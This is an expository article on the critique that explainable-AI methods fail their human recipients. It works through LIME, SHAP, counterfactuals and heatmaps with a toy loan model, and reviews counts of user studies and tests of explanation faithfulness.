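# The User-Focus Critique of Explainable AI

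## What explanation methods produce and who receives it

The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a given output. Doctors, loan officers and judges have to act on such outputs, and researchers hope explanations will help them do it well. The user-focus critique is the charge that many of these explanations fail the people who receive them, either because they do not match what the system does or because they match it but the recipient cannot understand them or has no use for them.

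Programs could explain their conclusions before the term "explainable AI" existed. In the 1970s, programs called expert systems reasoned from rules that specialists had written by hand. One, MYCIN, advised doctors on bloodstream infections. When a doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion, it printed the rules it had used, which most of today's systems can't do because they have no such list of rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

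### Black boxes and two ways of dealing with them

A machine-learning model is a formula, learned from data rather than written by a programmer, that turns inputs into an output. A lender, for instance, has records of earlier borrowers, including which of them failed to repay. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs fit those records well. When the lender enters a new applicant's details, which researchers call features, the model returns an output such as a risk score.

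A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. An engineer with full access to a model can print every number in it, but this usually explains very little. A modern system's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) calls it extremely hard to convey that state to a layperson in a form they could reason with. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists deep neural networks among the models too complex for people to interpret, along with random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool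 that US courts were using in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person would be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors for its calculation, and its owner does not publish the formula.

One remedy is to replace the black box with an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own rules serve as the explanation. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that used only age and the number of past crimes to predict re-arrest, and were as accurate as COMPAS. The more common remedy keeps the black box and adds a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training to explain the model's output. Because this explanation is separate from the model, the two can differ. Researchers call the degree to which they match "faithfulness".

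The usual reason for keeping a black box is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin disputes this for tabular data with meaningful columns, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Lenders mostly have such data, so a lender who chooses a black box should justify the choice. Nobody has a three-rule substitute for the large language models behind chatbots, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, a comparative study from 2026, classifies most of the explanation techniques used for them as post-hoc.

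Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. Neither can replace the other, because the features that matter most across all applicants may not be the ones that led to a particular refusal.

### A toy loan model

A hypothetical lender uses a model small enough that a reader can check explanations of it by hand. The model uses two features, low income and high debt. Every applicant starts with a risk score of 10. Low income adds 20 points and high debt adds 10. If an applicant has both, the model adds a further 30. The lender refuses anyone with a score of 40 or more.

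| Applicant | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10 | Approve |
| Low income only | 10 + 20 = 30 | Approve |
| High debt only | 10 + 10 = 20 | Approve |
| Both features | 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70 | Refuse |

The toy model is interpretable. It refuses applicants who have both low income and high debt and approves everyone else, and this rule is a complete global explanation of its decisions. In what follows, the lender's staff and customers have only the explanations and do not know the rule, but the reader can compare the two. The extra 30 points come from the combination of the two features, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

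### What the reader of an explanation sees

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. It usually appears on screen as a bar chart, with features that raised the score on one side and features that lowered it on the other. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026), the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods are LIME and SHAP, and both produce attributions.

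*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a black-box model's output for one case, LIME generates many altered copies of that case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model has predicted that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees a short list with sneezing and headache in green as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against. Such lists are deliberately short because no reader could take in hundreds of weights.

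Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and some starting value. SHAP adds the features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the output. This change can depend on which features have already been added, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

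The refused applicant in the toy model has both features and a score of 70. The starting point is the applicant with neither feature, who has a score of 10, so there are only two orders in which to add the features.

| Order | Low income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Debt first, then income | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

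The explanation is therefore "low income 35, high debt 25". The two numbers sum to 60, the difference between 10 and 70. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The calculation assigns 15 of the combination's 30 points to each feature.

For a model with n features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, it is always one half. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so for most large models the software estimates the values.

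An attribution depends on what is chosen to represent a feature's absence. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction. The toy calculation starts from one fixed applicant, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) call a "single-reference value" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. Suppose the lender instead compares the refused applicant with someone who has a low income and little debt, and therefore a score of 30. High debt now receives all 40 points of the difference and low income receives none. Both sets of numbers are correct for their own comparisons, so Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes an attribution to publish its reference too.

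LIME can give a third answer for the same applicant. If it gives a copy with one feature changed half the weight of the original, and a copy with both changed a quarter, the best-fitting sum assigns 40 to low income and 30 to high debt. It puts the applicant's total at about 67, while the model's score is 70. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its inventors chose the weighting by rule of thumb and the resulting attributions need not add up to the model's output.

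Explanation tools compute attributions and display them in separate steps, so the display can fail even when the attributions are valid. Zia and Malik tested the default SHAP and LIME plots on Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written right to left. The plots drew the letters in the wrong order and often broke joined letters apart, although the underlying attributions were valid. When the researchers ran text-recognition software on the labels, character error rates ranged from 0.820 to 0.979.

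For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the regions of the picture that most influenced the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a well-known method that traces the signal for a chosen answer back to one of the last layers of an image network and colours the areas that contributed to it. A doctor would see an X-ray with a bright patch on one lung. Rudin objects that the patch shows a location but not what the network did with it. In her example, the maps of one dog photograph for the answers "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

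A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it for automated decisions, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. They look for the smallest possible changes. A lender can give such an explanation without disclosing how the model works. The refused applicant in the toy model has two counterfactuals. Without the high debt the score would be 30, and without the low income it would be 20. Either score is enough for approval. Which counterfactual is more helpful depends on what the applicant can change, and Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer several.

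Explanation by example shows the reader other cases. The loan officer might see three earlier applicants with similar incomes and debts, together with the model's output for each. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, separate similar examples, which resemble the case in their features, from typical examples, which are representative of the model's answer. They showed prototypes of twelve forms of explanation to 32 laypeople. Participants found similar examples easy to grasp because they could reason by analogy, but the examples did not show which features to compare. Explanation by example also depends on what the reader already knows. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a task, recognising characters in an unfamiliar script, in which a non-expert may be unable to tell whether the examples support the model's answer.

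Finally, the reader may get sentences, such as "The application was refused because of low income combined with high debt." A programmer can produce them with a template. A language model can turn attributions into prose, as in Zia and Malik's software, which restricts the text to the features that the attribution method has identified. A language model can also write reasons for its own answers. All of these explanations look alike, although they come from very different procedures.

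### Who receives an explanation

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) proposed that researchers ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. They distinguished six roles around a machine-learning system. Other authors count four or five audiences. The recipients who matter most for the user-focus critique are the developer, the auditor, the decision-maker and the person affected.

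Developers want to find and fix faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, an accident of the dataset that would not hold elsewhere. A developer can act on this finding at once by cleaning the data and retraining the classifier. The developer of the toy model might ask whether the 30-point surcharge reflects real defaults or an error in the records.

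An auditor works on behalf of a regulator, a court or the lender to check whether the model complies with law and policy. Much of this work calls for global explanations, which can show, for instance, whether a harmless-looking feature stands in for sex or race. After a complaint, though, the auditor has to reconstruct a single past decision.

The decision-maker, such as a doctor with a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer with a score of 70 on the screen, receives the model's output and must act on it. Some decision-makers approve every output before anything happens, while others watch over a system and step in when it goes wrong. Both must decide whether to follow the model in a particular case, and they often know something the model does not. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to add it to the risk score by judgement, and many judges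 may not know that it is missing. Suppose the loan officer learns that a refused applicant starts a better-paid job next month. A useful explanation would let the officer work out that the applicant would no longer be refused on the higher income. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the employee who talks to the applicant may only pass on a decision whose logic senior staff have fixed, in which case the senior staff are the decision-makers.

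Wachter and colleagues list three aims for explanations to the person affected, such as an applicant, patient or defendant: to help them understand why the decision was made, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change for a better result next time. An applicant may also want to know why they are not creditworthy, which Martens and colleagues distinguish from why the system denied them credit. No explanation of the model can answer that question, because it is about the world, and a model can predict defaults well without representing their causes.

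Applicants' and lenders' interests can conflict. A counterfactual explanation that gives a loan applicant the exact income needed for approval also reveals the lender's threshold, and the lender may fear that applicants will game the system.

Explanations have tended to stay with the people who build the models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews in organisations that used these methods and found that the main consumers of local explanations were engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. AI has since spread widely through finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms were using AI. Nearly half of those firms reported only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows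 but understanding lags*. In 2025, Martens and colleagues found that research on explanations still concentrated on technical questions and often neglected what the recipients wanted to achieve. One of their examples of a bad explanation is a bank giving a lay customer a SHAP output as the reason for refusing credit.

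## The critique stated as an argument

According to the user-focus critique, failures like the bank's SHAP output are common and researchers rarely look for them. Supporters word the critique in different ways, but their basic argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An explanation is worth having because of what it does for the people who receive it.
2. Researchers design and test most explanation methods without those people.
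3. Many explanations do not match what the model does.
4. Many explanations are unintuitive to the people who have to decide.
5. So anyone who claims that a method explains a model to people needs evidence from such people.

If explanations exist for people's benefit, then "this method explains the model" is a claim about an effect on people. A textbook can be free of errors and still teach nobody algebra, so a publisher who says it teaches algebra should be able to point to students who learned algebra from it. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, which describes the field's end goal as satisfying "societal desiderata", the things society wants from AI.

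The argument needs premises 3 and 4 to rule out that explanations nearly always work, because then nobody would need to test each method. Researchers who never involve an explanation's readers can still find that it doesn't match the model, but they will have trouble noticing that it confuses people.

The refused applicant in the toy loan model shows the difference. Anyone can check by arithmetic that the attribution, "low income 35, high debt 25", adds up as it should. But to find out whether loan officers who read the chart realise that the model would approve this applicant if the debt were gone, someone has to show them the chart and ask.

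### Where the argument came from

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) gave the critique its best-known slogan in the title of their paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. They borrowed it from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves instead of for their customers. They feared the same for explainable AI, because the people building explanation methods understand the models better than anyone and are therefore badly placed to judge what a newcomer will find helpful.

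They backed this with a quick scan of the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI, 23 papers that researchers had suggested at the organisers' request. Miller and colleagues set aside one psychology survey and judged five other papers off topic, which left 17. Eleven of the 17 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one built its model on such research. Three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the remaining 14, four reported tests with people. One of those was the work on LIME, which Miller and colleagues praised for its series of experiments with human participants. The scan is small, and they called it merely illustrative.

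They proposed learning from research on how people explain things to each other and evaluating explanations with data from people. For the first proposal, Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most work in explainable AI relied on "the researchers' intuition" of what a good explanation is. For instance, people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and a list of weights may not tell them.

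Unlike those two works, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* looked at what companies were doing, through interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. The interviews suggest why explanations mostly stayed with engineers. Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for checking explanations, and the explanations often disagreed with the experts, partly because models had picked up accidental patterns in their data. Such disagreements are useful to engineers looking for faults, but companies are less keen to show them to customers.

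Other obstacles were more mundane. One insurer wanted to tell drivers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policy. The calculation took too long to be practical, and when the insurer ran it anyway, many of the drivers it returned were outliers who influenced everyone's price. Some interviewees also worried that explanations could leak information about the model or its training data.

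The exceptions were loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who received feature attributions and had to act on the outputs. Yet the organisations compared attribution methods for all three groups by completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the output they explain. This is the arithmetic check from the toy model, and it is the same test that was used when the explanations were for engineers.

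### How many papers test with users

Premise 2 is the easiest to check because it only requires counting papers. Three groups have done so, and their results range from under 1% to 22%.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve AI conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They kept 312 papers, published between 2014 and 2020, that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of those studies, so about one paper in twenty reported a test with the kind of person who might use the method at work. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable and may have been chosen for that reason.

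Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger set of papers in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. A second search picked out 253 whose titles or abstracts contained terms for human evaluation. The team read these, discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had evaluated something with people. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

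Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) published the most recent count in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They gathered 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

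| Count | Papers | Years | Who judged them | Share with user evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method | 2014–2020 | Researchers, by reading | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI in general | Past decade | Keyword search, then researchers read 253 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability | 2023–2025 | Language model | 11% |

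The 0.7% figure is less reliable than the others, although it has attracted the most attention. To count as a candidate, a paper's title or abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search missed papers that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases. It also missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text. The calculation counts all 18,001 papers outside the candidate set as having no human evaluation, though nobody read them to check.

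That makes 0.7% a minimum. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted. If all 607 belonged among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%. Suh and colleagues anticipated some of this and pointed out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The base is also a problem, because their search accepted any paper that mentioned explainable AI in its title or abstract. Presumably many of these papers apply a familiar method to a new dataset without claiming to improve on it. Suh and colleagues were also careless in describing their best-known predecessor, the 2017 scan. They write that none of its 23 papers included empirical testing, but its table lists five that did, one of them off topic.

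The gap between 22% and 11% could mean that researchers now test with users half as often as they used to, but differences between the samples could also explain it. A paper with "explain" in its title is probably more focused on explanation than one with "interpretable" somewhere in its abstract. Only a quarter of the 617 papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations, and about a fifth were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do, which often has no audience beyond other researchers. The choice of conferences matters as well. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference, both held in 2025, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of them, close to the older 22%.

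The language model may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). A 12% error rate could badly distort a figure as low as 11%, but the model probably did better on whether a paper reports a user study, which is a simpler question than most of the twenty.

Premise 2 still holds. Even on the most generous count, nearly four papers in five have no user evaluation, and Nauta and colleagues found that the share with a user study stayed around 20% over the years while the share with quantitative tests rose slightly. However, the counts with the higher figures leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so they describe AI researchers rather than everyone who studies explanations. They also count papers rather than methods, and someone else may later run a user study on a method that was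 first published without one.

### What people who use the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. Half of them had intended the explanations for experts outside machine learning, the audience at issue in the critique. Only four had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they had turned out as expected.

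Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen said they found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing a method, and they cited convenience and popularity more often than evidence. Eighteen picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, sixteen because it was popular, and ten because rigorous research supported it.

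Still, 26 of the 34 said that the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. A defender of current methods could fairly cite this, since these people found the tools useful in their work. But the figure is weak evidence, because people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and about 70% of the respondents worked in academia. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point to a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which some data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools that they misunderstood and misused. Because so few respondents had tested their explanations, their reports of being helped are hard to interpret.

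### Does every method need a user study?

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, think that the demand for user studies has gone too far. They divide the field into two cultures, which they call BLUE and RED. BLUE makes explanations for customers, patients and other users, and focuses on trust, ethics and legal rights. RED makes tools for the specialists who build and test models. They blame the field's troubles on several fallacies, including the belief that a user study is the "ultimate validation" of a method.

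Proponents of the critique argue that if a developer uses an explanation to find faults before release, the end user never sees it, so the end user's opinion of it is irrelevant. Reviewers who ask for user studies anyway make it harder to publish advanced tools for specialists. A study can also mislead if it recruits the wrong people. For example, medical students may struggle with an explanation that would suit an experienced radiologist. Some users also don't want to decipher explanations at all.

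The text classifier that relied on the word "Posting" is a good case for them. After retraining the classifier, a developer can measure its accuracy on fresh posts. If accuracy improves, the explanation has been useful, and a questionnaire could add little. Explanations used for scientific discovery can also be judged by their results. Biecek and Samek mention researchers who used them to find a new structural class of antibiotics, which chemists can test in a laboratory. Suh and colleagues concede that such work probably needs no broad evaluation with people, though they think it makes up a small part of the field.

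Still, the objection does not refute premise 1. Biecek and Samek propose that a method is good if it brings a measurable benefit, which may differ between a lay user, a radiologist and a developer. LIME's list of words was useful only because somebody saw that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and whether developers generally notice such things is a question about the people using the method. The data scientists misused their tools, which suggests that developers don't always notice. The objection does rule out a version of the critique that counts only lay users.

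Most supporters of the critique don't hold that version. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that they are mainly addressing methods that claim "explanatory utility for stakeholders", and they exempt research on the insides of models whose goal is scientific understanding. This is a fair reply, but it weakens their own statistics. If only some papers need a user study, the relevant figure is the share with one among papers that claim to help someone such as a doctor or a loan officer, rather than among all papers, and none of the three counts isolates that group. The closest available sample is the set of 237 on-topic papers that Suh and colleagues read because their titles or abstracts used the language of human evaluation. Of these, 109 did not evaluate their method with people. Some described their method as explainable by design, and others only compared its output with labels that people had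 supplied earlier.

Miller and colleagues never asked for an experiment in every paper, and they accepted tests without people as a valid way to evaluate explanations, especially early in development. Nauta and colleagues collected several reasons other researchers have given for such tests. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than participants could look at, and a user study done too early can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. Suh and colleagues answer that no drug company would sell a new drug without clinical trials, however well it had done in simulations and in mice. The comparison is a good one, but it supports both sides, because companies test on mice first and still need clinical trials to claim that the drug works in people.

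On this reading, the argument's conclusion applies to individual claims rather than whole papers. Timing a new algorithm is enough to show that it computes Shapley values faster, but showing that the resulting charts help loan officers requires testing them with loan officers, or at least with people who resemble them in the ways that matter for the task.

However, evidence from users is not enough by itself. Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues fear that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect over ones that reflect the model more accurately. Suppose a loan officer has always believed that debt matters more than income. The officer will probably like a chart that shows this, even if the model weighs the two features differently. To find out whether the chart is right, someone has to compare it with the model.

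## Consistency with the model

Anyone comparing a chart with a model must first decide what should match, and the usual definition of faithfulness does not specify this. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, prefer the word "fidelity" because "faithfulness" suggests belief or trust. They also want researchers to check fidelity before showing users an explanation.

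### Outputs, inputs and computation

An explanation can match a model by predicting the same outputs, by naming the inputs that matter, or by describing the computation that leads from inputs to outputs. These are easy to confuse. A reader who hears that an explanation reproduces 95% of a model's decisions may well conclude that the model works the way the explanation describes.

The toy loan model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know the lender's rule fits a weighted sum to the model's four scores. Researchers call a simple stand-in of this kind a surrogate. The weights with the smallest squared errors give

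surrogate score = 2.5 + 35 × (low income) + 25 × (high debt)

where each feature counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise.

| Applicant | Model's score | Surrogate's score | Error | Decision in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10 | 2.5 | −7.5 | Approve |
| Low income only | 30 | 37.5 | +7.5 | Approve |
| High debt only | 20 | 27.5 | +7.5 | Approve |
| Both features | 70 | 62.5 | −7.5 | Refuse |

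The analyst could truthfully report that the surrogate reproduces all four decisions and fits the scores well. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for. The model's scores have a mean of 32.5, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 2,075. The surrogate's squared errors add up to 4 × 7.5² = 225, so R² is 1 − 225/2,075, or about 0.89.

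The surrogate even uses the right inputs, but its score is off by 7.5 points for every applicant. It also omits the 30-point surcharge for combining a low income with a high debt, without which the lender would refuse no one. Clearing a high debt always removes 25 points in the surrogate, whereas in the model it removes 40 for someone with a low income and 10 for everyone else. If the lender lowered the threshold for refusal from 40 to 35, the surrogate would start refusing applicants who have a low income but no high debt, while the model would still approve them.

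The weights 35 and 25 are also the SHAP values from the earlier calculation. With two features, both methods average each feature's effect with and without the other, so neither shows how the features interact.

Larger models have the same problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that when models make the same predictions, SHAP can still attribute those predictions to different features. Matching outputs therefore cannot establish which inputs a model relied on, let alone how it combined them.

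### Stability, and whether the model is right

Faithfulness differs from stability, the property that similar inputs get similar explanations. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a lender. An explanation that cites the applicant's steady employment is unfaithful if the model doesn't use employment. An explanation is unstable if two runs of the SHAP software on the same applicant list different features as important, which can happen because the software draws random samples.

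A program that printed "low income 35, high debt 25" for every applicant would be perfectly stable but usually wrong. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly because the model's output does, as it may when two applicants whose incomes differ by one pound fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

This makes evidence of instability hard to interpret. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced exact ages with age bands and left the classifier unchanged. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but depending on the set-up, between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP attributions with no change of class. The paper also proves that banding the ages is equivalent to giving the same model a slightly different input, so SHAP may have been faithful to the model both times. This is a weaker defence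 of LIME, because its attributions were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's when the researchers simply repeated the calculation.

Faithfulness also doesn't require the model to be right. LIME's list of words was useful to the developer of the religion classifier because it was faithful to a foolish rule. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that a popular test, the Pointing Game, can penalise faithful explanations. The test checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object in the picture. Wang and Wang trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits, so that its weights gave the true explanation. Then they altered it so that the top-left corner pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. This left all the model's answers unchanged and its accuracy at 79.51%, but the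 true explanation's result on the Pointing Game fell from 100% to 0%. Explanations do well on the Pointing Game when they look sensible to people, but a faithful explanation of a model that behaves oddly should not look sensible.

### Tests that change the input

Most tests of faithfulness rest on a simple idea. If an explanation names the inputs that matter, changing those inputs should change the output.

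In the deletion test, researchers rank an image's pixels by attribution, blank out the top few, run the model again and record its score for the original answer. They repeat this until the whole image is blank. The faster the score falls, the better the explanation. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a good explanation makes the score rise quickly.

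Other tests suit explanations that pick out a set of features, R, without ranking them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formulas for two tests that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s(x) is the model's score for the input x. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the features that matter should lower the score. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those features alone should be enough to produce a similar score.

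If an explanation of the refused applicant's score names only low income, its comprehensiveness is 50, because the score drops from 70 to 20 without the low income. Its sufficiency is 40, because the score is 30 with only the low income. An explanation that names only high debt gets 40 and 50, which is worse on both tests, so low income is the better choice if the lender can name only one feature. But an explanation that names both features gets a perfect 0 for sufficiency whether it says they add up or act in combination, because these tests check the inputs and not the computation.

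Deletion test results also depend on the value that replaces each deleted pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that this choice can determine which attribution method scores best. They tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image network. When they changed the replacement from black to noise or to a local average, the ranking of the methods changed.

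They proved that this happens even with a linear model, whose output is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Setting a pixel to zero removes that product from the sum, so the best explanation ranks pixels by the product. Adding random noise to a pixel shifts the output by the noise times the weight, so the best explanation ranks pixels by weight alone. Each ranking is correct for the replacement used in its test, and the model doesn't determine which replacement to use.

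The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but for a bad reason. It starts from an image with almost everything missing, so methods got 80% of their score on images very unlike the network's training images. Picard and colleagues looked for a way to replace the missing parts that removes information and still leaves a normal-looking image. No existing replacement did both, so they designed one that improves the trade-off but has to be computed separately for each model.

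Tests that give a model unfamiliar inputs can produce absurd results. Wang and Wang used a deletion test to compare Grad-CAM heatmaps with maps of random numbers, and the random maps scored better. Deleting random pixels reduced the network's accuracy faster than deleting the ones Grad-CAM had highlighted, probably because scattered holes disrupt a picture more than a single patch does, regardless of which pixels the network relies on. Tabular data has the same problem. A test that replaces an applicant's age and leaves the other columns alone may create a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's score for this person is little evidence of how it scores real applicants.

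Even with a sensible replacement, the tests can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and a score of 20, in which removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compared three sets of attributions on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change an attribution predicts and the actual change. For the other two tests, R is the two features with the highest attributions.

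| Attributions for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different method scores best on each test. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to incomplete explanations rather than faulty tests. In their view, an explanation such as "these two features" is incomplete until someone specifies how to read it. It could mean that the output depends on the two features or that they are enough to produce it, and the explanation can be accurate on one reading and poor on the other. After analysing eight published tests this way, they concluded that researchers should justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. Otherwise, a developer can report whichever test makes a new method look best.

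### Tests that change the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a heatmap for a picture using a trained image network, then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output down to the input. After each step they made the heatmap again for the same picture and measured how similar it was to the original. Randomizing all the weights erases everything the network learned, so a heatmap that looks the same before and after cannot be showing what the network learned.

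A second experiment used training data with shuffled labels, so a picture of a shirt might be labelled "boot". The network could only memorise these labels, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Two methods passed both checks: Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp pictures, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Other methods gave mixed results. In the maps from Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible long after randomization had erased what the network had learned about birds, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector,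 a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps. A doctor could easily mistake a crisp outline of a lung for evidence about the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Random noise gets excellent results because one noisy map never resembles the next, so the test favours noisy methods, whatever causes the noise. They also argue that a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay blank in the heatmaps from before and after randomisation. When they tested the same methods by covering parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation did better than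 the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

Both of their points are sound, but neither justifies a method whose maps change little when the whole network is random, because by then the lower layers retain nothing learned. The test is good at catching heatmaps that have little to do with the model, but passing it shows only that a heatmap depends on the model in some way.

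### Data with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building test cases in which they already know what matters, as with the toy loan model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this for simple images, time series and tables, and measures how far each method's attributions are from the known answer.

Guidotti's earlier tests of this kind gave discouraging results, which Stefanowski (2026) summarises in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*. Rule-based explanation methods missed more of the true conditions as the number of features grew. Attribution methods overlooked relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Stefanowski concludes that a surrogate can agree closely with a model's outputs without finding the features behind them.

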